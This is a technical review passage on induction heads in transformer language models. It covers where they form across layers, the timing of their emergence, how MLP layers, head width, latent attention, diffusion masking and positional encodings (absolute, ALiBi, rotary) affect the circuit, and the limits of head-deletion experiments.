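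Later work on open models shows a similar spread. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) located induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The table combines Xu's final heads with the locations from the sweep and numbers layers from 1.

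| Model | Number of layers | MLP layers | Location of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only | 2–6 | no | last layer |
| Small with MLPs | 5–6 | yes | more in the second-to-last layer |
| Full-scale | 24 and 40 | yes | mostly in the first half |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | yes | layers 5 and 8 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | yes | layers 3, 5 and 13 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | yes | layers 6, 8, 10 and 13 |

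Olsson and colleagues report these locations without explaining them. One plausible reason is that, in a model with MLPs, the layers after an induction head could turn the token it retrieves into something more useful. In an attention-only model, the copied token is ready for the unembedding, so little is lost if the head comes last, where it can use everything the earlier heads have written. The translation head mentioned earlier fits this explanation because it is in layer 7 of 40 and contributes only weakly to the output directly. But no one has tested the explanation on the sweep, and width, depth and training data all change together between the small and full-scale models.

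The layers that contain induction heads can also change during training. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it gives the correct position at least 50 times the attention it gives a baseline position. In Pythia 1B, a head in layer 6 had a ratio of 164 at about 6 billion tokens but had fallen to the threshold by 300 billion, while a head in layer 8 that did not qualify at first rose to 113. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first available checkpoint were in layers 7 and 8. Their ratios fell from 156 and 165 to 1 and 3, while that of a head in layer 10 rose from 25 to 165. OLMo's circuit lost no heads and gained one in layer 13.

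In each model, these new induction heads are in deeper layers than the heads that faded or formed first. Perhaps induction tends to move to later layers as training goes on, though the evidence is a handful of heads in three models. In all three, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. Where induction heads are found therefore depends on the length of training as well as the architecture, and the small models in the sweep stopped training at 10 billion tokens.

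### Why deleting heads is less informative in models with MLPs

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads supply most in-context learning by deleting one attention head at a time, more than 50,000 times across models and snapshots. They rate the evidence for this as strong in small attention-only models but only medium in small models with MLPs, although they did the same experiment on both.

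The difference comes from how the parts of the model add up. With the attention patterns held fixed, an attention-only model computes its logits at position $i$ as a sum,

$$\text{logits}_i \;\propto\; W_U\, e(t_i) + \sum_h W_U\, o_i^h ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $o_i^h$ is what head $h$ adds at that position. (The final normalisation rescales the whole sum, hence the proportionality sign.) The first term depends only on the current token, so in-context learning must come from the heads. Deleting a head removes its terms from the sum, which makes the resulting change a fair measure of its contribution.

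An MLP layer breaks this additivity. Suppose one head sends the value $a = 1$ to an MLP neuron, another sends $b = 1$, and the neuron outputs $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 1. Deleting either head brings the output to 0, so each head appears to be responsible for all of it. If the layer computes $\min(1, a+b)$ instead, deleting either head changes nothing, so both appear useless even though deleting both brings the output to 0. Deleting a head can also do damage unrelated to the head's role, by shifting the typical input of a neuron that only needed that input to stay constant.

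In both kinds of model, the final normalisation can also hide the loss of a head if another head does similar work, and the in-context learning score, being a difference between two losses, can rise when the model gets worse. Deleting most of the other heads raised the score, apparently because the damaged model could predict fewer tokens without the context and had more to gain from it.

There are no deletion experiments on the full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the compute for each test grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a full set of deletions on a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the full-scale models is based on the similarity between their training curves and those of the small models.

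Deleting heads also gave less clear-cut results in the small models with MLPs. In the four-layer model, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. In the six-layer model, deleting one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from deleting the others. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained. Oddly, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that is not an induction head, but deleting it looked like reversing the phase change.

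Scherlis's replication at Redwood Research, which replaced heads' attention scores with idealised ones, also used only two-layer models without MLPs. Those models often had just one head of each type, which makes such a replacement easy to interpret. The induction heads' output matrices did some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, so this behaviour doesn't require an MLP layer.

### What MLP layers add to the circuit

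Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, worked out which parts of a two-layer transformer different forms of induction require. They write the basic form as a function of the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$\mathrm{IH}(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \frac{\exp(x_L^\top W x_{s-1})}{\sum_{r=2}^{L-1}\exp(x_L^\top W x_{r-1})}\; x_s .$$

This compares the current token $x_L$ with each earlier token $x_{s-1}$ and returns a weighted average of the tokens that followed those earlier tokens. Unlike the strict task of Sanford and colleagues, it counts every earlier match, as real induction heads do.

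Two layers with one head each and no MLPs can approximate this function for sequences of any length. If the token vectors have $d$ entries, a width of $2d$ is enough regardless of sequence length, because it has room for the current token and the previous one. The first head attends by position alone, with a penalty of $p$ for each further step back, and the second head does the matching and copying. In the first head, the previous token receives a share of about $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention, which is 99.3% for $p = 5$. The error of the whole circuit is at most a constant times $e^{-p}$.

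The next form of induction head matches the last $n-1$ tokens instead of one. Two layers without MLPs can still do this with separate first-layer heads for the preceding tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that with $H$ heads, the error is at most $(C/H)^q$ for any whole number $q$, where $C$ grows in proportion to $nq^2$. They also trained such models with $n = 4$ on sequences of ten symbols. A model with eight heads and width 8 learned the task, and one with two heads and width 2 failed. Because heads and width changed together, this doesn't show whether the smaller model failed from having too few heads or too little width.

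An MLP layer can replace most of those heads. With an MLP layer, the construction from *What One Cannot, Two Can* in the previous section needs only one first-layer head, but it requires higher numerical precision.

In the third form, an MLP does something that extra heads of the same kind cannot. An attention head scores two vectors $u$ and $v$ with the product $u^\top W v$. If each vector holds several tokens, the score is a sum of terms that each involve one token from $u$ and one from $v$. Some rules for what counts as a match can't be written as such a sum.

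For example, suppose every token is $+1$ or $-1$, and the head must attend to places where exactly one of the last two tokens matches its counterpart in the current pair. If the current pair is $(u_1, u_2)$ and an earlier pair is $(v_1, v_2)$, the product $u_1 v_1 u_2 v_2$ is $-1$ when exactly one token matches and $+1$ otherwise. No sum of products of one $u$ with one $v$ can separate the two cases. But the product also equals $(u_1 u_2)(v_1 v_2)$. Since each pair is already in one position's vector, an MLP in the first layer can compute $u_1 u_2$ at one position and $v_1 v_2$ at the other. The second-layer head only has to multiply them.

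Wang and colleagues use the same idea for a general similarity function $g$. They expand it as

$$g(u,v) = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, \phi_k(u)\, \psi_k(v),$$

let the first-layer MLP approximate the functions $\phi_k$ and $\psi_k$, and let the second-layer head add up the products. The error has one part that shrinks with the number of heads, as before, and a second part proportional to

$$\frac{L^{1/(1+2\alpha)}}{M^{\alpha/(1+3\alpha)}},$$

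where $M$ is the width of the MLP and $\alpha$ describes how well-behaved $g$ is. For $\alpha = 1$ this is $L^{1/3}/M^{1/4}$, so the MLP must grow as $L^{4/3}$ to keep the bound constant. That is much weaker than the guarantee for basic induction, which doesn't depend on length. It is also an upper bound on the error of one construction, and training may find something better.

These proofs show what MLP layers make possible, but they don't show that the induction heads of large models use MLPs in this way, even though some of those heads match abstract patterns, such as a month followed by an animal. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads apply the same basic mechanism to more abstract features, but they could not yet reverse-engineer heads in models with MLPs.

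### Timing across model sizes

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form, which suggests that depth does not affect timing much. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, the smallest with two layers and eight heads per layer and the others with 125 and 350 million parameters. They also included the public Pythia models. For each run, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted a piecewise linear function to that curve, and defined its first bend as the point of emergence.

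Their formula, which uses only batch size and context length, predicted this point well across all the models, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. In tokens instead of updates, the formula becomes

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size $B$ makes the heads appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. They would appear after about 19 million tokens with a batch of 4 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and after about 820 million with Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In comparisons between models from different laboratories, differences in batch size could easily hide an effect of architecture or be mistaken for one. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six configurations with three random seeds each and found little variation in the timing.

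The regression tested the number of parameters, which rises with both depth and width, rather than depth alone. It is still reasonable to infer that depth alone has little effect, since otherwise width would need an opposite effect that cancelled it almost exactly.

Checkpoints of the Pythia models are consistent with the formula. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examines eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models and finds that induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven. Xu's data for Pythia 1B show that at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the head that later became the strongest gave the correct position only 3.9 times the baseline attention. At step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), some head in the model reached 125 times the baseline. Most of the rise therefore happened between those two checkpoints, shortly after the formula's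 predicted start at 820 million tokens.

The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. These models were trained on about a million tokens per step, or some 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. For those settings, the formula puts the phase change at roughly 370 million tokens, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. The models' context was longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained with, and the long warm-up of the learning rate may have delayed the heads. The formula therefore does not hold for all transformers, and training settings that it leaves out can apparently matter more than depth.

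The training text also matters, mainly for whether induction heads form and how strong they become. When Aoyama and colleagues lowered the share of natural-text training chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the heads grew more slowly but did not start significantly later. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, none formed. They then generated text in which they controlled how often A recurs after a pair "A B" and how often B follows it again. How often B follows had more than twice the influence of how often A recurs. According to their fitted boundary, for heads to form, B must follow about 89% of the time if only 1% of tokens are such recurrences, and about 37% of the time if 10% are. A model with enough layers for induction can therefore still fail to learn it if repetition in the text is too rare or too unreliable.

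### Timing with and without MLP layers

All the models Aoyama and colleagues studied have MLP layers, so their results can't show how removing those layers affects timing. Olsson and colleagues trained twelve small models that allow a direct comparison, with and without MLP layers at each depth and with the same width, number of heads, data and schedule. They describe the results as essentially the same for both kinds and give a single range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for all twelve. They don't report the difference in timing between the two models at each depth, and a small difference would be hard to interpret anyway because each model was trained only once. A large effect of MLP layers on timing looks unlikely at this scale, but a moderate one remains possible.

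Theory gives some reason to expect the same abrupt change in both cases. Wang and colleagues analysed a two-layer model without MLPs that learns two things at once: to output the token two places before the current one, and to do induction. The first needs only a positional preference, a single number that affects attention directly and starts to move immediately. Induction needs a match between query and key, and its strength is the product of a query weight and a key weight. Both start near zero, and each one's rate of change is proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially from a tiny value. The loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to

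$$\frac{(1+a)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

and then falls suddenly. Here $\sigma$ is the starting size of the weights, $w$ the strength of the match to be learned, and $a$ the weight of the positional task relative to induction. Doubling the sequence length doubles the wait. No MLP plays any part in this, so MLP layers are not needed to explain why induction heads form late and abruptly. The proof does train the two layers one after the other and uses single numbers as tokens, which keeps it some way from real training.

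Muşat and colleagues also saw a delay followed by a sudden drop in loss without MLPs, but in their model the delay grows with the square of the context length. They left MLPs out as "neither necessary nor useful" for their task. Their models learned the task without MLPs, which shows that MLPs aren't necessary, but showing that they aren't useful would require a comparison with a model that has them.

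Two experiments come closer to such a comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs on a small set of Wikipedia text. Again, the positional weights grew first, while the query and key weights grew slowly and then faster. The loss left its plateau as the query and key weights sped up. However, they tracked the overall size of the weights, not the induction heads themselves. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model and a standard transformer with MLPs on the same task, inferring how to label a new item from labelled examples. Both models formed the same sequence of circuits. Early in training, both attended to the labels in the context and otherwise relied on the current token. By the end, the first layer linked the parts of each example and the second attended to the labels. The paper compares which circuits appear but doesn't quantify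 any difference in speed.

Xu's comparison of OLMo 1B with OLMoE is the nearest thing to a controlled change in the MLP layers in large-scale pretraining. OLMoE replaces each MLP layer with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them. By Xu's criterion, OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and OLMoE had at least five by 20 billion. But OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and OLMo's first, at 2 billion, already contains one of its three final induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because its checkpoints probably begin after the phase change. It is therefore impossible to tell from these checkpoints whether the experts sped up or delayed the first induction heads.

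## Width, head design and the attention mask

To form induction heads, a transformer needs enough layers and enough room in each position's vector for both the token and a record of the previous token. That room depends on the width of the residual stream and on how the model divides that width among its heads. The attention mask determines which neighbours a position can record.

### Two tokens in one vector

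The two-layer construction of Wang and colleagues has width $2d$ because the token and its predecessor, with $d$ entries each, occupy separate halves of the vector. The embedding puts the token $x_s$ in the first half, and the first layer writes its predecessor into the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_s \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} x_s \\ x_{s-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second-layer head computes its query and values from the first half and its keys from the second, so the score is $x_L^\top W x_{s-1}$, as induction requires. If the first layer instead added the predecessor on top of the token, the score would have four terms:

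$$(x_L + x_{L-1})^\top W (x_s + x_{s-1}) = x_L^\top W x_{s-1} + x_L^\top W x_s + x_{L-1}^\top W x_{s-1} + x_{L-1}^\top W x_s .$$

Only the first term is induction. In the text A B … A, the second term is as large at the earlier A as the first term is at B, so the head would attend to both positions. It would also copy a mixture of A and B from B's position.

A head that matches the last $n-1$ tokens needs each vector to hold $n$ tokens, and the construction for it has width $nd$. Wang and colleagues tested $n = 4$ and $d = 1$, which gives a width of 4, and only the successful model reached that width. They then fitted a linear map from that model's first-layer output to the last four symbols. The fit improved greatly during training, which supports the idea that the first layer stores recent tokens for the second.

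Language models are too narrow to give each token its own coordinate. With one per vocabulary entry, $2d$ would be about 100,000 for GPT-2, whose smallest version has width 768. Models instead represent tokens as nearly perpendicular directions. The record of the preceding token has even fewer dimensions available, since a head of dimension 64 can write to at most 64. That is probably enough, because if the records were random unit vectors with 64 entries, the right one would score 1 and the best of 500 wrong ones about 0.4.

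Trained models seem to use a small part of the stream for this. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) identifies a "bridge subspace" that earlier heads write to and later heads read from when computing attention. The subspace had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the width in the other models. Removing it from the attention calculation greatly reduced accuracy, while removing everything else did little harm.

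Several heads may contribute to the stored record of the previous token. In the model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), most heads in one early layer show at least weak previous-token behaviour, and they write to largely different subspaces. Even the strongest puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) finds three previous-token heads that feed several induction heads. Each of the three is enough to bring at least one strong induction head above chance. Designs that mix neighbouring keys and values inside the head can work without the stored record, and a later section describes a test of one such design at narrow widths.

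### The number and size of heads

At a fixed width, adding heads makes each head narrower. At width 256, a single head has 256 dimensions, while 32 heads have 8 each.

Basic induction needs only one head per layer, which is all that the two-layer models of Muşat and colleagues had. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) reports that extra heads helped a model memorise data but made no significant difference on tasks that required in-context learning or generalising from a template. Longer matches can require more heads if the model has no MLP layers. The limit that Rajaraman and colleagues prove for two-layer models with one first-layer head rises with the number of heads. Under the same assumption, $H$ first-layer heads can't support an induction head of order $H + 3$ or higher, so order 10 takes at least eight first-layer heads.

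Narrow heads also limit what attention can compute. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) explains that a head of dimension $r$ can't compute the plain dot product of two vectors with more than $r$ entries. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) proves that one full-width head can find a vector's nearest neighbour, and that in some settings doing the same with narrow heads takes a number of them exponential in $d - r$. Matching a token is also a nearest-neighbour search, but over a finite vocabulary, where an approximate product usually suffices. The result is a greater concern for inputs that vary continuously in many dimensions.

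Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation of Parameters in Transformers*, studied the balance between the number and size of heads. They bound the error of a layer that retrieves preceding tokens, which is what the first layer does in induction. For one preceding token with $d$ entries, and $H$ heads that share a width $D$, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{D/H}{d}} + \frac{1.3\,e^{0.02}}{H},$$

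leaving out a term for random error. The first part is zero once each head is at least $d$ wide. With $D = 128$ and $d = 16$, the expression gives 0.33 for 4 heads, 0.17 for 8 and 0.79 for 16, so the best choice is 8 heads, each just wide enough for a token. The second part falls with $H$ because the construction combines heads whose attention fades with distance until together they pick out one position. It is pessimistic for the immediate predecessor, which a single head can isolate if its attention fades steeply enough.

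Yu and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers of width 256 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads per layer. The data were 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of ten and containing repeated five-token patterns. They report a trade-off between the number of heads and their size, and say that certain configurations were robust across random seeds, but they don't state the size of the effect. They ran each configuration with three seeds and kept only the best run, so the results don't show how often a configuration fails. With only ten distinct tokens, even an 8-dimensional head has almost enough room to give each token its own direction. They measured prediction error rather than attention patterns, so the experiment doesn't show which models formed induction heads, and it is a poor guide to the best number of heads for a language model.

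The number of heads can also change how abrupt learning looks. *Beyond Induction Heads* compares models with 1 to 16 heads on the task of labelling a new item from examples. Accuracy rose in jumps with one head and smoothly with several. In a four-head model, two heads in each layer implemented the circuit that ignores the context, and the other two implemented the circuit that uses it fully. Perhaps a single head has to lose one circuit before it can learn the next. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in individual heads.

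*Selective Induction Heads* studies a task in which the model must choose among several distances. Performance improved with each added second-layer head until there was one for each candidate distance.

A model may need fewer induction heads if another component does the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying head to the output of models with 1.7 billion parameters. On repeated random sequences at length 128, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

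### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention changes what a head can read. DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeek-V2 model to reduce the memory that a model needs for past keys and values. At each position, the layer compresses the residual vector $x_j$ into a short vector $c_j$, from which every head $h$ computes its values and most of its key:

$$c_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_D x_j), \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h c_j, \qquad k_j^h = \begin{pmatrix} W_{UK}^h c_j \\ \mathrm{RoPE}(W_{KR}^h x_j) \end{pmatrix}.$$

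RMSNorm rescales the vector, and RoPE (rotary encoding) rotates part of the key by an angle that depends on position. Information about the previous token, used in the key, and about the token itself, used in the value, must now both pass through $c_j$, unless the positional part of the key carries some of the content. The width requirement therefore applies to this bottleneck as well as to the residual stream.

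The design separates content from position, which suits the induction circuit because a previous-token head can use the positional part and an induction head can use the part from $c_j$. Ordinary rotary models learn a similar division. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measures how strongly each head's weights couple to the rotary encoding in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Stronger induction heads had weaker coupling, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74.

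S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, examined a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers, eight heads per layer and a 128-dimensional bottleneck. They pretrained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple stories from TinyStories. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, counting from 0. They place the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, although their list of the strongest includes one in layer 10 with a score of 0.953. All of these previous-token heads come before layer 12, as the induction circuit requires.

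The induction heads scored 0.19 to 0.25. These scores cannot be compared with the usual prefix-matching scores, because S and colleagues measured attention on 50 story passages of 64 tokens, which contain fewer matches than repeated random tokens.

S and colleagues suggest that the shared bottleneck makes induction heads cluster in one layer. Once $c_j$ in some layer holds both the token and its predecessor, every head in that layer can use them, whereas heads in other layers depend on their own layer's compression. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their other measurements give it little support. On average, 59 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the compression matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), so a lack of space seems unlikely to be why the heads cluster. At layer 12, a linear classifier could identify the current token from $c_j$ 73% of the time, compared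 with 97% from the residual stream. They did not test for the previous token, which the induction head needs in its key.

Induction heads can also share a layer under standard attention, as they did in the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues. But in GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) finds two of the strongest induction heads in neighbouring layers, 5 and 6 counting from 0. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained one model with one seed and had no matched standard-attention model. A proper control would be a standard-attention model of the same size, pretrained and fine-tuned in the same way, with its heads scored by the same measures. Each design would also need several seeds. Scoring the heads on repeated random tokens before and after fine-tuning would show whether the stories affected the result. A third model with separate bottlenecks for keys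 and values could test whether sharing a bottleneck is the cause.

### Induction without a causal mask

Training a masked diffusion language model replaces a random share of the text with mask tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts from mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. It has no causal mask, so a position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

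Masking changes how the model finds a match. In A B C X A [M] C, where [M] hides a B, the model can't compute a query from the current token, because every masked position has the same embedding. It has to identify the position by its neighbours. One layer is even less adequate here than in a causal model, because the query at [M] contains only the mask token and the position.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only diffusion and causal models with one, two and three layers, using three seeds for each. All the models had width 512, 16 heads per layer and a context of 512 tokens. The diffusion and causal models differed only in training objective and attention mask. Catruna and Radoi tested them on sequences in which a block of 256 random tokens appears twice. The induction score is the gain in the correct token's log probability over a control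 sequence without the repetition.

The induction scores of one-layer diffusion and causal models stayed near zero. Deeper models acquired induction abruptly after 8,000 to 24,000 steps, or about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens, with the diffusion models ahead of the causal ones. Part of this lead may come from the test, which lets a diffusion model use both neighbours. Two-layer diffusion models copied about equally well from the past and the future, scoring 4.13 nats when the visible copy came first and 4.07 when it came second.

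To find the circuit, Catruna and Radoi converted the diffusion models to versions without layer normalisation and replaced one head's output at a time with its average on control sequences. In every run, one first-layer head recorded the token on the left and another recorded the token on the right. Four or five heads in the second layer used these records to attend to the matching position. The table gives the range over three runs at each depth, in nats.

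| Layers | Score, source before | Score, source after | Loss without previous-token head | Loss without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.54–3.88 | 3.70–3.84 | 2.07–2.47 | 1.62–2.11 |
| 3 | 4.51–4.73 | 4.48–4.85 | 3.00–3.30 | 2.16–3.30 |

The two losses can add up to more than the whole score because both disrupt the same copying step. In the three-layer models, the last layer added only a weaker group of similar heads.

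In the example, the previous-token head writes a record of A at both B and [M], and the next-token head writes a record of C at both. An induction head compares the two records from one of these pathways. The first layer therefore supplies both the query and the key, combining Q-composition and K-composition. In the weights, the term that compares records from the same pathway contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score before the softmax, and no other term reached 2.4. By the width count above, B's vector must now hold three tokens instead of two.

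Either pathway can work alone. Catruna and Radoi had the models predict a hidden token between X and Y. One earlier passage matched only X and supported answer A, while another matched only Y and supported answer B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and disabling the next-token head shifted it towards A.

Access to both sides also explains the diffusion models' higher scores. The two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 nats when the four nearest tokens on each side of the mask were visible, but 2.23 when the only visible tokens around the mask were the four nearest on the left. The causal model scored 3.46. The nearest tokens matter most. The diffusion model's score was 2.28 when one neighbour on each side matched the source and 4.29 when two did, and longer matches added almost nothing. Weaker first-layer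 heads that attend two positions away supply part of the context from the second neighbours.

These are small models without MLP layers, and Catruna and Radoi tested them on random tokens, so larger diffusion models may work differently. Diffusion models that corrupt text with random tokens instead of masks may also need a different circuit, since they have no mask token to show which positions were corrupted. There is some evidence of similar heads in other models that fill in masks. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies protein language models on about 3,000 proteins with approximate repeats, hiding one position in each. Some heads attend from one copy of a repeat to the aligned position in the other, in patterns that closely resemble induction in text models.

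## How positional encodings let a head find the previous token

In the standard induction circuit, a head in an early layer attends to the previous position, whatever token is there. A token's embedding doesn't indicate whether it came just before the current one, so the head must rely on the positional encoding or on positional information derived from the causal mask. The head's score for position $i-1$ has to exceed its scores for all other visible positions. As with the match in an induction head, a margin of 10 is enough to put about 98% of the attention on one position out of 500. How a head can reach such a margin depends on the positional encoding.

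### Absolute embeddings

A model with absolute embeddings adds a vector $p_i$ to the token embedding at position $i$. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, the first-layer score has four terms:

$$e(t_i)^\top W e(t_j) + e(t_i)^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e(t_j) + p_i^\top W p_j .$$

Only the last term doesn't depend on the tokens. A previous-token head makes this term large at $j = i-1$ and keeps the other three small. The weights that Bietti and colleagues constructed do this by storing each pair of neighbouring positions separately, which would mean 1,023 pairs for GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens.

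If the embeddings are regular, a single rule can replace this list. In the sinusoidal embeddings of the original transformer, each pair of coordinates is $(\cos\theta i, \sin\theta i)$, with a different $\theta$ for each pair. Rotating each pair back by its $\theta$ turns $p_i$ into $p_{i-1}$ at every position. If $W$ performs this rotation, each pair contributes $\cos(\theta(i-j-1))$ to the score, which is highest at the previous token, $j = i-1$.

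In the smallest version of GPT-2, the learned positional vectors form a helix. A similar rotation should therefore work, but experiments published online suggest that the model does something else. Replacing the vectors of every ten neighbouring positions with their average hardly changed the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads or the model's output. The output began to deteriorate only with groups of 50 or 100.

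The causal mask supplies the missing information. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all the tokens so far, so their output depends on how many tokens there are and adds new information about position to the residual stream. To isolate this information, the experimenter fed the model 1,024 copies of one token and subtracted the average vector, leaving only what varies with position. By layer 2 (counting layers and heads from 0), the result is again a helix, but different from the original.

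Head 2 in layer 2 uses this second helix to produce scores that rise steadily with position near the current token. The mask removes everything after the current token. The head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current position and leaves the previous token with the highest score.

When a positional encoding changes slowly, attention scores separate neighbouring positions far better on the steep part of a cosine than at its peak. With $\theta = 0.01$, a score of $\cos(\theta(i-j-1))$ peaks at the previous token, where the curve is flat, so that token scores only 0.00005 higher than its neighbours. On the steepest part of the curve, neighbouring positions differ by 0.01, or 200 times as much. This matters in a trained model because other information leaks into the positional directions and can easily outweigh a tiny difference.

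The method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the head then suppresses the previous token as well. It is also imprecise. The head's second most favoured distance receives a third as much attention as the previous token, compared with only 1% in head 11 of layer 4. Head 11 works differently, in that its scores peak directly at the previous position, and it seems to combine what several less precise heads have already written. Averaging the recomputed positions in groups of ten badly damaged the head in layer 2, but doing so just before layer 4 did little harm to head 11. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 did disrupt head 11.

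Induction in GPT-2 small depends partly on head 11. In one test, the prompt led the model to repeat the phrase "ninja turtle pirate", and after the second "ninja" it gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. The experimenter changed the head's attention so that "pirate" instead of "turtle" received the record of "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. Changing the attention without doubling the output had little effect, probably because the earlier previous-token heads still supplied the correct record. GPT-2 small therefore spreads the shift over several layers, although its embeddings seem to allow it in one. This may partly explain why two of its strongest induction heads are as late as layers 5 and 6.

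### Positions in the queries and keys only

 For the small models in their sweep, Olsson and colleagues used a variant of standard positional embeddings similar to the one that *Shortformer* (2020) introduced under the name position-infused attention. The model doesn't add $p_i$ to the residual stream. Instead, every layer adds it to the vectors from which it computes queries and keys, and leaves it out of the values:

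$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

*Shortformer* did this so that a model could reuse its stored outputs from an earlier stretch of text, which would be impossible if those outputs contained their old positions.

The score still contains the term $p_i^\top W p_j$, so a head can still find the previous token. This may even be easier in later layers, because each layer receives the positions again. However, the content that the head brings back changes. As *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out, the attention weights in the first layer depend on position, but the head's output is a weighted sum of embeddings that contain no position.

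The scheme of Olsson and colleagues gives the standard circuit a small advantage because the previous-token head writes the same record $r(A)$ wherever A appears. With ordinary absolute embeddings, a previous-token head that attends to an A at position 2 copies $W_O W_V(e(A) + p_2)$, and the induction head has to ignore the part that comes from $p_2$.

### Distance penalties

Other models also keep positions out of the queries and keys, and add to each attention score a bias that depends only on the distance $i-j$. If the head can learn a separate bias for each distance, it can easily become a previous-token head. It needs a bias of 10 at distance 1 and zero elsewhere to reach the 98% calculated above, provided the tokens themselves don't affect the scores.

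ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, uses a straight line instead:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} - m\,(i-j).$$

The penalty $m$ applies to each step back, so it favours the current token over the previous one. If the tokens don't affect the scores, each step back multiplies the attention weight by $e^{-m}$. In a long text, the current token then receives $1 - e^{-m}$ of the attention and the previous token receives $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$. The previous token's share peaks at 25%, when $m = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Increasing $m$ further shifts attention from the previous token to the current one.

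The share of $1 - e^{-p}$ in the two-layer construction described earlier therefore applies to a head that can't attend to its own position, so that the previous token is the nearest one available.

An ordinary ALiBi head can come close to this by doing what GPT-2 does and lowering its score for tokens that match the current one. If it lowers that score by $c$, and the current token doesn't occur elsewhere nearby, the previous token receives

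$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{1-e^{-m}} + e^{\,m-c}}$$

of the attention, or 98.7% for $m = 5$ and $c = 10$. A doubled token causes the same trouble as in GPT-2. With these numbers, the head splits its attention almost equally between the current position and the one two steps back. The damage is smaller than it sounds, because the current token is then the same as the previous one, and half of the record is still correct.

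In practice, the penalty is usually much less steep. ALiBi fixes the slopes before training, and with eight heads they run from 1/2 down to 1/256. Even if a head with a slope of 1/2 puts no attention on its own position, it gives only 39% to the previous token, 24% to the one before it and 14% to the one before that. The first layer can't use token content to sharpen this pattern, since any token may be the previous one.

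A later head can still do induction with such a blurred record, but it needs a stronger match. Suppose that A B C occurred earlier and the current token is A. The position of B contains a record of A with weight 0.39, and the position of C contains one with weight 0.24. If the induction head multiplies these weights by about 32, B's score exceeds C's by 5.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is the scheme in Gemma, Llama 3 and many other language models. It leaves the residual stream alone and rotates the queries and keys. A head with $d$ dimensions splits each query and key into $d/2$ pairs of numbers. At position $i$, it turns the $k$-th pair through an angle of $i g_k$, where

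$$\rho(g) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos g & -\sin g \\ \sin g & \cos g \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_k = 10{,}000^{-2(k-1)/d} .$$

The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Some models replace 10,000 with a larger number, such as 500,000 in Llama 3, which slows every pair except the first.

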